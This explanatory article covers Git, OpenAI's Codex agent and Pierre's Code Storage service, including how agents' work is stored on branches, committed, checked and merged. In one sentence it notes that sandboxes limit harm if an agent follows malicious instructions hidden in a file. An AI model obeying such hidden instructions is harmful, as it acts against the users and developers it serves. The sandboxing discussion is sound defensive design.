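# Pierre's Code Storage and Git infrastructure for Codex coding agents

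## What is Git, and how do coding agents use it?

OpenAI announced on November 4, 2026 that it will buy the Pierre Computer Company. Pierre's service, Code Storage, lets other companies' applications store code and track its history with Git. After the purchase closes, OpenAI plans to add Code Storage's features to Codex, its coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps.

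Git is a version control system that records successive versions of a set of files, so that programmers can see what changed, return to an earlier version, and combine work they did separately. Linus Torvalds created Git in 2005 to manage the source code of Linux, and most software teams now use it. A project's files and their recorded history form a repository. Coding agents work on the same repositories as human programmers and run the same Git commands.

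### How Git stores a project

Git stores everything in a repository as objects, which are records that never change. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory by listing the name of each entry and the object that holds its contents, which is a blob for a file or another tree for a subdirectory. Git's online handbook compares this arrangement to a simplified Unix file system. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project. According to Git's documentation of its data model, a commit contains pointers to the top-level tree and to its parent commits, an author and a committer with a timestamp for each, and a message. The first commit in a repository has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a commit that joins separate lines of work has two or more.

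These pointers are hashes, which Git computes by running an object's type and contents through a cryptographic function. Each hash is normally forty hexadecimal digits long and serves as the object's identifier. A commit's hash is called the commit hash, or SHA, after the function's name. Since the commit contains the hash of its top-level tree, and the trees contain the hashes of the blobs, the commit hash depends on every byte of every file. It also depends on the parent's hash, and therefore on the entire history. Changing one character in an old commit would give that commit and every commit after it a new hash.

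Commit hashes are useful with agents, whose working environments often disappear when a task ends. If a test passed on a certain commit, a developer can use its hash to retrieve exactly the same files a month later and run the test again.

Git stores the full contents of files but reuses whatever has not changed. In a repository of 1,000 files, a commit that changes two of them creates two new blobs and points to the existing blobs for the other 998. It also creates a new tree for each directory above a changed file. Git cannot edit a commit in place. Even `git commit --amend` writes a new commit with the same parent and leaves the old one unchanged.

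### Branches and other refs

Forty-digit commit numbers are hard to remember, so Git lets users create names that point to commits, called refs. Branches and tags are both refs. When someone commits on a branch, Git moves the branch forward to the new commit, whereas a tag usually stays where it is, for instance on the commit that a company released as version 1.0. Most projects have a primary branch named `main`.

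Git creates a branch by writing a name and a commit hash, without copying any files. A hundred branches that start from the same commit share all its objects, so giving an agent a separate branch for every task takes almost no extra storage.

Refs also determine which objects Git keeps. Git can follow refs to commits, commits to their parents and trees, and trees to their blobs. It never deletes an object it can reach this way, but it may eventually delete the others. The reflog, a local log of each ref's past positions, protects abandoned commits for a while, and programmers often use it to recover from mistakes. But Git does not share the reflog with other machines. If an agent commits its work in a temporary environment and never sends the commit elsewhere, both the commit and the reflog disappear with the environment.

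### Clone, fetch and push

Cloning a repository makes a first copy of it, normally with its complete history. Fetching downloads commits that have appeared on the server since then, and pushing sends commits to the server. Almost everything else in Git happens on the local copy without a network connection. Git also records locally where the server's branches stood at the last contact, under names such as `origin/main`. The message that a branch is up to date with `origin/main` is based on this record, not the server's current state, so an agent that relies on the message without fetching first can start from old code.

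Git transfers objects in packfiles, compressed bundles that it also uses for long-term storage. A packfile holds some objects whole and others as instructions for rebuilding them from a similar object, so twenty versions of a long file that differ by a few lines take up little more room than one. During a fetch, the client sends the hashes of the commits it wants and of commits it already has. The server works out which objects are missing, packs them and sends them. That calculation uses processor time and memory on every fetch, a load that is modest with a few dozen programmers but serious with thousands of agents. For short tasks, a shallow clone reduces the amount of data by fetching only the most recent commits.

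A push sends a packfile to the server, along with a request to move a ref. If the branch on the server has gained a commit that the sender does not have, Git rejects the push by default, and the sender has to fetch the new commit and combine the two lines of work before trying again. A forced push skips this check and can remove other people's commits from a branch, which is one reason teams restrict who may do it.

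### Diffs and merges

A diff is the list of lines that differ between two states of the files. An edited line appears twice, once as a removal and once as an addition. When a user wants to see what a commit changed, Git calculates the diff by comparing the commit with its parent, because it doesn't store diffs with commits. It can compare any two commits in the repository in the same way.

A Git merge uses three versions of the files instead of two. Suppose a web service has a five-line settings file and `main` points to commit C. Agents A and B each start a branch from C. Agent A doubles the timeout in line 1 and commits. Agent B, working independently, changes the region in line 5 and commits.

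| Line | Commit C | Agent A's branch | Agent B's branch | After both merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | timeout = 30 | timeout = 60 | timeout = 30 | timeout = 60 |
| 2 | retries = 3 | retries = 3 | retries = 3 | retries = 3 |
| 3 | log = brief | log = brief | log = brief | log = brief |
| 4 | cache = off | cache = off | cache = off | cache = off |
| 5 | region = us | region = us | region = eu | region = eu |

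A developer merges agent A's branch first. `main` hasn't changed since C, so Git can move it forward to agent A's commit. Merging agent B's branch takes more work, because `main` now contains a change that agent B's branch lacks. Git finds the most recent commit that both branches descend from, their common ancestor, which is C, and compares each branch with it. Line 1 changed only on `main` and line 5 only on agent B's branch, so Git takes 60 for line 1 and `eu` for line 5. It saves the result as a new commit with two parents. Without the common ancestor, Git would have two different timeouts and no way to determine which one was the edit.

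Both agents start again from the merged commit and edit line 2. Agent A raises the number of retries from 3 to 5, and agent B raises it to 10. Agent A's branch again merges without trouble. When the developer merges agent B's branch, Git reports a merge conflict because the two sides differ from the ancestor's 3 and from each other. Git stops the merge, writes both versions into the file between marker lines, and keeps the competing versions in its index, the list of files from which it builds the next commit. A person or an agent then has to choose 5, 10 or some other number and commit the result. If both agents had chosen 5, Git would have merged the branches without a conflict. Git also reports a conflict when two branches change neighbouring lines, even if they don't change the same line.

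A clean merge shows only that the edits did not conflict as text. If agent A renames a function while agent B, in a different file, adds a call to it under its old name, Git can merge the two branches without a conflict, but the program breaks. Careful teams therefore run their tests on the merged code as well as on each branch. This matters more when the edits come from agents that have not communicated with each other.

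### Git hosts and pull requests

Git is a program and a storage format, and anyone can run it on a laptop without an account. A Git host is a service that keeps repositories on its servers, receives pushes and answers fetches. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best known. Code Storage is also a host, but its customers operate it from their own software. Hosts add features that Git lacks, such as user accounts, rules about who may change which branch, and a website for reading the code.

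The host also provides pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch, with a page where people can discuss the diff. The host usually calculates this diff from the common ancestor, so reviewers see only the changes made on the branch, not unrelated work that has reached `main` since. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, and the host can start automatic tests. If the author pushes more commits to the branch, the pull request includes them. Eventually someone with permission merges the branch or closes the pull request.

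The host keeps the comments and approvals in its own database, and a clone does not include them. A company that changes hosts can move its entire commit history with two or three commands, but it has to separately export its record of who approved what, and why.

### Codex and the course of one task

OpenAI first released Codex, a software development tool, in April 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. A desktop app for managing its agents followed in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By July, OpenAI had moved Codex into the ChatGPT app alongside ChatGPT Work, a product for research, documents and other office tasks. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) described the boundary between the two as vague, since both can read files, use tools and work for long periods (*每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了*, 2026). Developers can also run Codex from a command line or inside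 a code editor, and OpenAI's manual lists GitHub code review and a Slack connection among its cloud features. At its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI added Linux and phone versions, and cloud tasks that continue after the user closes the laptop, according to ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

At the same conference, OpenAI gave its newest user figure, more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). This is only an upper limit for Codex. In June, when OpenAI still counted Codex separately, it reported more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). The number of people who now use Codex to write code is not public.

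Suppose a user asks Codex to repair a login form that rejects passwords containing a space. In the browser version, the user first connects a GitHub account, which lets Codex access the repositories and create pull requests, according to OpenAI's guide *Codex web*. The user then selects a repository and a branch or commit to start from. OpenAI's servers create a container, an isolated environment that serves as the agent's sandbox, and copy the repository into it.

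Before the agent begins, a setup script installs the libraries that the project needs. If a saved container from an earlier task exists, a maintenance script updates it instead. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that the setup phase has full internet access to download software, while the agent works offline unless the user has allowed connections. The container also keeps the agent away from the user's own computer and from unrelated data, according to OpenAI's security documentation. These restrictions limit the harm an agent can do if it misreads its instructions or follows malicious ones hidden in a file.

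The agent searches the code for the password check, edits it, runs the tests, reads any errors and edits again. This loop depends on a command that can show whether the work is done. For the login form, the agent might write a test that submits a password with a space and confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the new. Committing the fix and the test adds two blobs, the trees above them and a commit whose parent is the one the task started from. Codex then pushes a new branch to GitHub and opens a pull request. The developer reads the diff and either merges it or requests a correction, which Codex adds as another commit on the same branch. Developers who started the task from their code editor can instead apply the diff to their local files.

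Codex can also do the whole job on the developer's computer. Two agents in one directory would overwrite each other's files, so each needs a separate working directory. Git's worktree feature gives one repository several directories, each with a different branch checked out, that share one store of objects. Worktrees keep the agents' edits apart but do not restrict what the agents can do to the machine. Codex restricts that with a local sandbox, which limits where commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must get the user's permission.

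Working directories and branches multiply because people increasingly run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found in the company's usage data that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more simultaneous agents at some point each week. Tasks are also getting longer. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours, by the paper's estimate, rose nearly tenfold. If three agents start from the same commit in the morning, each may have changed dozens of files by evening, and `main` may have new commits by then. Every file that two of the agents changed is a possible conflict.

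## What is Code Storage, and who uses it?

Code Storage is a paid Git host for companies that need to store the code their AI products write for users. In the login-form task, Codex started from a repository that the developer already kept on GitHub, but many AI products have no existing repository to start from. A person without a GitHub account describes an app, an agent writes it, and the company has to store the files and every later version. The person may never learn that a repository exists.

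### From GitHub rival to storage service

Jacob Thornton and Ian Ownbey founded Pierre in San Francisco in 2023. They met as early engineers at Twitter, according to *Pierre*, a company profile by Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed them. Thornton co-created Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages. In 2016 the two founded Bumpers, a mobile app that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later bought.

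Pierre's first product was a code review tool. The founders thought that pull requests on GitHub lacked context, took too long to approve and shut out colleagues who weren't engineers. Their tool let an author put explanations beside the code, rearrange a diff and split up a large pull request. Designers could use it to comment on images.

The plan soon grew. Arc's *A Convo w/ Jacob Thornton* (2023), a profile from the maker of the Arc browser, describes Thornton as "building a new git platform" that would take engineers from an idea to a live preview. An undated FAQ, apparently written by Pierre, sets out a business model of charging per seat, charging extra for automated building and testing, and eventually offering versions that large companies could run themselves.

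A full rival to GitHub needed its own Git servers. Most competing review tools avoided running their own by building on GitHub's API, which lets other programs use the site. Thornton later wrote on the forum Hacker News that, about a year and a half into the project, a few companies asked how Pierre was scaling Git. Some months later, Pierre was running separate groups of servers for several companies whose products generate code, and the storage layer became the business. 吕 (2026) reported in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* that Pierre raised about $24 million in all. Y Combinator lists a team of ten.

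### Why Pierre launched it

Pierre Computer Company announced Code Storage on October 14, 2025. Its launch post, *Introducing Code.Storage* (2025), lists problems the company kept hearing about. Several concern teams that had rebuilt parts of Git on general file storage, such as Amazon's S3 or Cloudflare's R2, and on databases such as Postgres.

Suppose an app builder stores a project's forty files in S3. To let users undo a change, it needs a database table that records which versions of the files belong together. To let them try two designs side by side, it needs another table for branches. If it uploads forty new files and crashes before updating the database, the database no longer matches the files. Git already handles all this with trees, commits and refs.

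Teams that instead used GitHub told Pierre that keeping their own copies in sync with GitHub was complicated and slow. They also feared that Microsoft would cut off access to GitHub's API, especially since Microsoft had moved GitHub into its AI organization. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so a startup that relies on GitHub's API depends on a competitor. Pierre, which sells an alternative to GitHub, called this fear "overwhelming" but named no worried company and no case in which Microsoft had cut anyone off.

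### What a program can do with it

Programmers can create a repository with one function call. In Pierre's Python SDK, a library they add to their own software, the call is `create_repo()`. They can supply an identifier or let the service generate one. The service then provides a web address that works with `git clone`, as a GitHub address does.

Pierre also has SDKs for TypeScript and Go. Programs in other languages can send equivalent requests over the HTTP API, and people can use a command-line tool. Code Storage's API index recommends ordinary Git when a working copy of the files already exists, and the API for software that runs without a Git client. To commit through the API, a program sends the new files with a branch name, an author and a message. The service builds the commit and returns its hash, so the program doesn't have to clone the repository first.

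A program can read a repository the same way, by listing the files on a branch, fetching one of them, or downloading an archive of only those that match a pattern. It can also search the repository for text, which helps an agent that needs three relevant files out of several thousand. The service reports each push through a webhook, an HTTP message sent to an address the customer chooses. The customer's software can respond by building the app or refreshing a preview.

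A customer can fork a repository, which in Code Storage means making a lightweight copy within the same account. An app builder might keep a template with a working login page and fork it for every new user. The service also supports Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension that stores large files separately and keeps small pointers to them in the repository. For work in progress, it offers ephemeral branches.

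Pierre added much of this after the launch. Pierre Computer Company's *Changelog* dates GitHub sync to November 2025, forks and text search to January 2026, and merging to April 2026. LFS was still listed as planned after the latest entry, from May.

### What it leaves out

Thornton answered questions about Code Storage on Hacker News in February 2026, while it was still in private beta. He called GitHub "a social consumer coding product" with user accounts, discussion, code review and automated testing, and described Code Storage as "headless" infrastructure with no users and no review features. He compared it to Stripe, which processes payments inside other companies' websites, and wrote that "end users wont really know we exist."

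Customers have to build the features that Code Storage lacks. Its API can return the diff between two branches and merge them, but it has no pull requests, so a company that wants an approval step has to design the approval page and decide who may approve changes. The company can keep the approvals in its own database or attach them to commits as Git notes, which add text to a commit without changing its hash.

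Thornton's most concrete comparison was of an agent editing ten files. Through GitHub's REST API, he wrote, a program looks up the starting commit, creates a branch, uploads ten blobs, creates a tree and a commit, and moves the branch to that commit. That takes about fifteen requests, and the program may have to keep retrying when GitHub is busy. With Code Storage, it sends the whole diff in one request. However, he chose GitHub's longest method for the comparison, and its GraphQL API can commit changes to several files in one call.

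Others in the discussion doubted the need for a new host. One said their company created hundreds of GitHub repositories a day with only occasional API outages. Another expected services built for agents to die out once established ones added features for agents. Thornton replied that Pierre was selling storage to platforms that generate a lot of code, and wasn't trying to attract their users. That answers the second objection better than the first. At a few hundred repositories a day, the case for switching rests mostly on convenience and reliability. It is stronger for a company like the app builder Lovable, which creates more than 8 million repositories a week, according to *How Lovable stores code at scale with Code.Storage* (Thornton, 2026).

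### Working alongside GitHub and other hosts

A customer whose users already have code elsewhere can link a Code Storage repository to the original. Pierre offers three kinds of link:

| | GitHub App sync | Public GitHub mode | Generic sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with | GitHub | Public GitHub repositories | GitLab, Bitbucket, Gitea, Forgejo, Codeberg, SourceHut |
| Forwards pushes to the original host | Yes | No | Yes |
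| Copies changes from the original host | Through webhooks, on request and after each push | Once | On request and after each push |
| Supports Git LFS | Yes | No | No |

GitHub remains the authoritative copy in the first mode. According to Code Storage's *GitHub Sync*, agents clone and fetch from Code Storage, which forwards each push to GitHub and then copies the result back. Reads don't wait for that copy, so an agent can briefly see old code. If an agent needs the newest version, the customer's software should wait for the webhook that reports a completed sync.

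Syncing reduces the number of requests a customer sends to GitHub, but it only partly protects against the cutoff that Pierre's customers feared. If Microsoft withdrew a customer's access, the history already copied to Code Storage would survive, but new pushes to the linked repository would presumably fail because they go through GitHub. To stop depending on GitHub, a company has to keep its main copy in Code Storage, which makes it dependent on Pierre instead.

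### Customers and what they store

*Git infrastructure at scale*, Pierre Computer Company's main product page for the service, names six companies. Lovable, Bolt and Anything turn written descriptions into working apps, and Amp is a coding agent. Poke is a personal assistant that people use by text message, and Parahelp makes agents that answer customer-support requests. Pierre adds "many others" without giving a number.

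According to the same page, these customers store generated code, memory files, design artifacts and legal documents. Pierre doesn't specify which company stores what, so it's unclear from the page whether Parahelp, for example, stores code. Thornton wrote on Hacker News that some customers also used the service behind design tools and systems for managing sales contacts.

Memory files are notes that an agent keeps between sessions, since a language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. A support agent's file might record that a certain customer runs an old version of the software. Code Storage's *Load Agent Memory* advises a separate repository when the notes need their own access rules or must be deletable separately, and suggests one per project, user or company. Before the agent reads its notes, the application should save the branch's current commit hash. If the agent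 later gives a strange answer, a developer can check the notes it had read and revert the commit that introduced the mistake.

Documents benefit from the same history, although Git's diffs work much better for plain text. For Word files and images, the history shows that a file changed, but usually not what changed in it.

### What it costs

Code Storage charges for storage by the hour and for data by the gigabyte. A repository counts as hot if someone has touched it in the last seven days and cold otherwise. Cold storage compresses inactive code and costs one twenty-fifth as much as hot storage.

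| Charge | Price | Cost of 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Hot storage | $0.005 per GB per hour | $3.60 for 30 days |
| Cold storage | $0.0002 per GB per hour | About $0.14 for 30 days |
| Inbound data (pushes and other writes) | $0.06 per GB | $0.06 |
| Outbound data (clones and fetches) | $0.15 per GB | $0.15 |

The cheapest plan, Starter, has a minimum spend of $20 a month, which is not an additional fee, according to Pierre Computer Company's *Pricing Simulator for Code Storage*. The simulator's example includes 20 GB of hot storage, 250 GB of cold storage, and 250 GB of data transfer in each direction. For an average month of 730 hours, storage costs $109.50 and data transfer costs $52.50, for a total of $162. Enterprise customers can negotiate discounts and have dedicated servers.

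If a user generates a 100 MB project, looks at it once and never returns, the project costs about 10 cents in the first month: $0.006 for the upload, $0.084 for seven days of hot storage and $0.011 for the remaining 23 days at the cold rate. Each later month costs less than 1.5 cents. The $20 minimum covers nearly 200 such projects in their first month.

For an app builder with a million of them, the first month would cost about $101,000 and each later month about $14,400. Ownbey wrote on Hacker News that Pierre moves a repository to cold storage once nobody has read it for a week. If the app builder ran a weekly security scan that read every project, they would all stay in hot storage, which would cost $360,000 a month.

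Some commenters on Hacker News called the prices far too high, and one objected particularly to the charge for inbound data. That charge is minor for small projects that people soon abandon. In the example above, it accounts for about 6% of the first month's cost.

### Limits and guarantees

A repository can hold up to 32 TB, and Pierre sets no limit on the number of repositories or on total storage. Pierre lists "30+" concurrent writes but doesn't specify whether this applies to one repository or to a customer's whole account.

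Pierre also advertises unlimited request rates, promising "No rate limits" in *Introduction*, the opening page of the Code Storage documentation. On the product page, it reports having seen more than 500 Git requests per second to one repository and more than 15,000 API requests per second. Yet according to the API index, the service can reject a request with a 429 ("too many requests") reply, which gives a minimum time to wait before trying again. Successful replies don't include a fixed limit because "capacity is dynamic".

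Both descriptions can be accurate if "unlimited" means that customers have no set quota, such as 5,000 requests an hour. The servers can still run out of capacity, and customers can't predict when. Software that uses Code Storage therefore has to be able to wait and retry, just as it would with a host that publishes its limits.

Pierre Computer Company promises 99.99% uptime in each calendar month, which allows a little over four minutes of downtime in 30 days. Its *Service Level Agreement* (2025) excludes upgrades, emergency repairs and up to two hours of scheduled maintenance a month, so the service could be down for much longer without breaking the promise. The compensation is small. An unplanned 21-hour failure would reduce availability to about 97.1%, and the customer could claim a 4% credit, or about $6.50 on a $162 bill. The largest credit, 25%, applies only when availability is below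 92%, which means more than 57 hours of downtime.

The agreement also defines availability as the service being ready to help with "the labeling of Customer Data". Code Storage doesn't label data, so Pierre probably adapted the text from another company's contract. Pierre Computer Company's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to use the service "for the benefit of a third party", although Pierre sells it to companies that store their own users' projects. Large customers can negotiate separate terms, but a startup that accepts the standard ones breaks them, on a literal reading, when it stores its users' projects.

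Customers keep all rights to what they store, and Pierre may use it only to provide the service. In most cases, the terms exclude claims for lost data and cap Pierre's other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Unless an order form provides otherwise, either side can end the contract for any reason, effective on the last day of the month in which the notice arrives. If Pierre gave notice on November 29, a customer would have until November 30 to move its repositories.

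## How does an agent's work pass through Code Storage?

An agent's work usually enters Code Storage on a temporary branch, builds up there as commits, and reaches `main` through a merge. The customer's software calls Code Storage for each step. Suppose an app builder stores the code for a user's online shop in a Code Storage repository, and the user asks for the same repair as in the Codex example, which is to make the login form accept passwords that contain a space.

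### Starting a session

The app builder's backend, meaning the servers the company runs itself, first creates a branch for the task. The backend holds the private key to the company's Code Storage account and never gives it to the agent's sandbox, where unchecked code could read and leak it. The backend might name the branch for session 42 `sessions/42`. It can start the branch from the newest commit on `main` or from any commit hash. Code Storage's *Store Session State* recommends using one branch per session and recording the repository, the branch and its newest commit hash in the backend.

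The session's branch is an ephemeral branch, a feature Pierre added two weeks after the launch. *Ephemeral Branches* (Solomon, 2025) described the feature as a disposable namespace "designed for LLM driven workflows". A namespace is a group of names that a system keeps separate from others. In Git, the full name of the branch `main` is `refs/heads/main`. Code Storage puts the session's branch under `refs/namespaces/ephemeral/refs/heads/sessions/42`, according to its reference for merges. Programs can reach the branch with ordinary Git commands through a second URL for the same repository, which has `+ephemeral` before `.git`.

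The two namespaces keep branch names separate but share one store of objects, as Code Storage's *Ephemeral Branches* explains. The session's branch therefore takes up extra space only for what the agent changes. Because the store is shared, a program with a normal read address can fetch a commit from an ephemeral branch if it knows the full hash, so the separation doesn't keep the code secret.

When a customer has linked a repository to GitHub, Code Storage forwards normal pushes there but not pushes to the ephemeral namespace. An agent may save dozens of unfinished states in an hour. Forwarding them all would fill the user's GitHub repository with abandoned branches and could start GitHub's automatic tests on code the agent was still writing. The exception is large files that the agent uploads through Git LFS. With GitHub App sync, these still go to GitHub, even from an ephemeral branch,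 so Pierre advises customers to keep them out of session states for now.

Cloudflare has its own Git storage service, Artifacts. Its *Best practices for Artifacts* instead advises a company with 10,000 agents to create 10,000 repositories, so that one agent's mistakes and clean-up can't affect another's work. Branches in a single repository are easier to compare and merge than separate repositories, because Git needs both histories in one place. A Code Storage customer can combine the two approaches by giving each user's app a repository and each session a branch.

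### Saving work as commits

The agent finds the password check in `src/auth.ts` and edits it. Its sandbox disappears when the task ends, so the new version has to reach Code Storage before then. The agent can send it through the API or with an ordinary Git push.

*CreateCommit Endpoint* (Ownbey, 2025) describes the API method for automated edits for which a full Git workflow would be "slow or impractical". The request lists each path to add, replace or delete, followed by the file contents in pieces of up to 4 MiB. Files not listed carry over from the previous commit, so the agent in the example sends only `src/auth.ts`. All the changes in a request take effect together in one commit. A program that already has a diff can send it through a related call instead.

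To push with Git, the sandbox needs a URL containing a temporary credential, which the backend requests from Code Storage and passes on. The sandbox then clones the repository, and the agent edits, commits and pushes. In the Code Storage sandbox guide's examples for the sandbox providers E2B, Modal and Daytona, the URL expires after an hour. The E2B and Modal examples use a shallow clone to save time. This method is convenient for agents that already use Git commands, but their local commits aren't safe until they are pushed.

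Pierre suggests one commit for each state that another process must be able to read or restore. For the login form, the agent might commit once when it has a test that fails on the old code, and again when the test passes. While the agent works, the app builder's website can show the user a live diff of the branch, as Code Storage's *Show Live Diffs* describes.

Pierre's sample code saves a small file, `.agent/task.json`, in the same commit as the source code to record that the task is in progress. One hash then identifies both the code and the status, so a program that reads them can't combine new code with an old status. But the file is an ordinary part of the project, so a later merge will carry it into `main` unless the agent deletes it first.

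### Checking for a competing write

A program that saves through the API can include the hash of the commit it expects to find at the end of the branch. Code Storage makes the change only if the branch still points to that commit. Suppose a fault in the backend starts two workers for session 42 when the branch points to commit A:

| Step | What happens | Branch points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers 1 and 2 both load the files from commit A | A |
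| 2 | Worker 1 saves a change and expects A; Code Storage creates commit B | B |
| 3 | Worker 2 saves a change and expects A; Code Storage refuses with `precondition_failed` | B |

Neither worker had to lock the branch in advance. A lock would have been a problem if a worker had crashed while holding it. Worker 2 should now stop, and the backend should reload its session record to see which worker is supposed to be writing.

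The check is optional. According to Code Storage's *createCommit()*, a request without an expected hash moves the branch forward unconditionally. Suppose worker 1 corrects line 10 of `src/auth.ts` and worker 2 corrects line 200. Each sends the whole file, but worker 2 leaves out the expected hash. Worker 2's copy still has the old line 10, so it overwrites worker 1's correction in the newest version of the project, although commit B preserves the correction in the history. A Git merge would have combined the two edits, but this call replaces the file.

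Pierre's guides give conflicting meanings for the error code `precondition_failed`. In the session guides, it means that the branch has moved. In the Code Storage guide to agent memory, a moved branch produces `conflict`, while `precondition_failed` means that the new files are identical to the old ones and the program can treat the save as a success. A newer version of the memory guide renames several calls but keeps this rule. If a customer follows the memory guide and the service behaves as in the session guides, the customer's software will report rejected work as saved. A program can avoid this mistake by looking up the branch's current hash after either error. If the hash is still the expected one, there was nothing new to save. If it has changed, another writer has updated the branch.

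The same lookup is necessary after a timeout, when the program doesn't know whether its save went through. Suppose worker 1's request created commit B but the reply never arrived. If worker 1 resends the request, still expecting A, Code Storage will reject it, and worker 1 may wrongly conclude that another worker has taken over. Pierre advises reading the current hash, applying the intended change to the current files and saving with that hash.

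Git provides a similar safeguard for pushes by rejecting outdated ones by default. A forced push would override this safeguard, so Pierre recommends using the limits in each sandbox's credential to forbid forced pushes on session branches.

### Passing a commit hash to another process

Once the agent has saved its fix, another agent might test it in a separate sandbox. Pierre recommends that the backend send the testing agent a pointer rather than copy the files across. The pointer consists of the repository's identifier, a commit hash and, if necessary, a file path. The testing agent uses it to download the file, or to request the diff between that commit and an earlier one.

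A pointer is a few dozen characters long regardless of the project's size, and it always refers to the same files. If the first agent saves another commit while the tests are running, the testing agent still works on the version it received, and its report applies to a known hash. If the testing agent received a branch name instead, it might download one file before the new commit and another after it.

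The hash is useful only as long as the commit exists. Code Storage keeps a commit readable while any ref can reach it, so the backend shouldn't delete the session branch until every process that received a pointer has finished. This is easy to miss when one program issues the pointers and a separate clean-up job deletes old branches.

### Resuming after a sandbox fails

Suppose the sandbox stops responding after commit B. The backend starts a replacement and looks up the session's branch and latest commit hash in its own record. If the new sandbox needs only the files, it can download commit B's files as a compressed archive. If it needs to make commits with Git, it clones the repository, fetches commit B by its full forty-digit hash and creates a local branch there. Code Storage's *Resume Sandbox Work* gives the commands for both methods. The replacement can come from a different provider,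 which helps when the original has an outage.

The SDK can't look up a single branch directly. If the backend loses its record of the hash, it has to page through the list of branches until it finds the right one.

The old sandbox may still be running behind a broken network connection. If it reconnects, it and the replacement will both try to continue from B. The expected-commit check lets only one of them do so, but it doesn't distinguish the replacement from the original. If the old sandbox saves first, Code Storage accepts its commit and rejects the replacement's.

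To lock out the old sandbox, the backend has to shut it down, record the session's new owner and create a new write address for the replacement. Pierre also recommends short-lived addresses. If the backend issued a one-hour address at 2:00 and replaced the sandbox at 2:20, the old sandbox's address could still work until 3:00. Forbidding forced pushes would not stop the old sandbox from adding a commit directly after B, because that is a normal push.

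The replacement can narrow this gap by immediately saving a small commit, for example one that names the new owner in `.agent/task.json`. The branch then moves past B, and Code Storage rejects API writes that give B as the expected commit and pushes based on B. But an agent whose push fails will often fetch the new commit, merge it and push again, as Git's error message suggests. Companies that need stricter protection can keep write credentials out of sandboxes and route every save through the backend. The backend can then reject saves from the old sandbox as soon as it records the new owner.

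### Running several attempts at once

Agents can produce different answers to the same task, so a company may have several try it and keep the best result. Code Storage's *Run Parallel Attempts* uses four agents. The backend chooses one commit, such as B, and creates four ephemeral branches that point to it.

Creating a branch in Code Storage copies no files, since a branch is only a name for a commit. But each sandbox needs its own copy. Four clones of a 100 MB project transfer 400 MB, which costs 6 cents at Pierre's price for outbound data.

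Each sandbox gets its own branch and credential, and B is the expected commit for its first save. When the agents finish, the backend requests the diff between B and the latest commit on each branch. All four diffs start from B, so they contain only the agents' changes and nothing that reached `main` in the meantime.

Pierre lets the customer choose the winning version using tests, a reviewer or some other method. The size of the diff is a poor guide by itself. For the login form, one agent might correct the pattern that forbids spaces, while another makes an equally short change that deletes spaces from the user's input. Both versions accept "blue horse" as a password, but the second also accepts "bluehorse". Only a test for that case, or someone who reads the code closely, would catch the mistake.

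If the third attempt is the best, the backend promotes it to a normal branch with a name such as `agent/fix-login`. According to Code Storage's *promoteEphemeralBranch()*, promotion moves the branch out of the ephemeral namespace, and Code Storage then includes it in any sync with GitHub. The commits keep their hashes, so earlier test results still apply to them. A developer who prefers GitHub can open a pull request there from the promoted branch.

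The backend then deletes the other three branches with a call that *deleteBranch* (Unknwon, 2026) describes as useful for agents' short-lived branches. Deletion removes the refs but leaves the objects in place for the time being. Commit B survives because the promoted branch descends from it. The commits that belong only to the losing attempts become unreachable, and Pierre promises to keep objects available only while a ref can reach them. A company that wants to study failed attempts later therefore needs to keep their branches. Deleting a branch also doesn't reliably erase a password that an agent committed by accident, since the object containing it may remain for some time.

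Two details in the guide's sample code could cause errors. It gives attempt branches names like `sessions/42/attempt/1`, alongside the session branch `sessions/42`. Git normally doesn't allow both names in one repository, because it treats slashes in branch names like those in file paths. Unless Code Storage relaxes that rule, customers will need a different pattern, such as `attempts/42/1`. The sample code also requests only 100 ephemeral branches when it collects the results, and stops with an error if an attempt isn't on the list. Thirty sessions with four attempts each would exceed that number.

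### Previewing and merging the result

By the time the app builder has chosen a winner, other sessions may have changed `main`. *Preview Merge* (Bednarz, 2026) introduced a call that the backend can use to check for conflicts before merging. It takes the two branch names and returns "clean" or "conflicted" without creating a commit or moving a ref. The call requires only read permission.

If the preview is clean, the reply also shows whether a merge would create a new commit, move `main` forward, or do nothing because `main` already has the changes. If there is a conflict, the reply lists the affected files. On request, it includes up to three versions of each file: the common ancestor's, the one on `main` and the agent's. The agent can use these to write a combined version and commit it to its branch. For very large conflicts, Code Storage leaves out the contents of some files and gives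 the reason.

According to Code Storage's *previewMerge()*, the preview has no option for an ephemeral source branch, so the backend has to promote the branch first. The merge itself doesn't require promotion. *Merge* (Ownbey, 2026) describes moving agents' work directly from an ephemeral branch into `main`, which avoids the promotion step but apparently rules out the preview.

Code Storage's `merge()` offers three strategies. `merge` makes a regular merge. `ff_only` only moves `main` forward, and fails if `main` has commits that the agent's branch lacks. `ff_prefer` moves `main` forward if it can and otherwise creates a merge commit. With `merge` or `ff_prefer`, the customer can squash the branch, which turns all its changes into one new commit on `main`. This makes the history much easier to read after a session with thirty commits named "Save session state". But the squashed commit doesn't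 link to the original thirty, so they will eventually become unreachable if the company deletes the branch.

`main` can also change between the preview and the merge. The customer can pass the hash of `main` from the preview, and Code Storage will refuse the merge if `main` has changed since. This works well for a few agents, but if twenty finish together, one merge succeeds and the other nineteen have to run their previews again.

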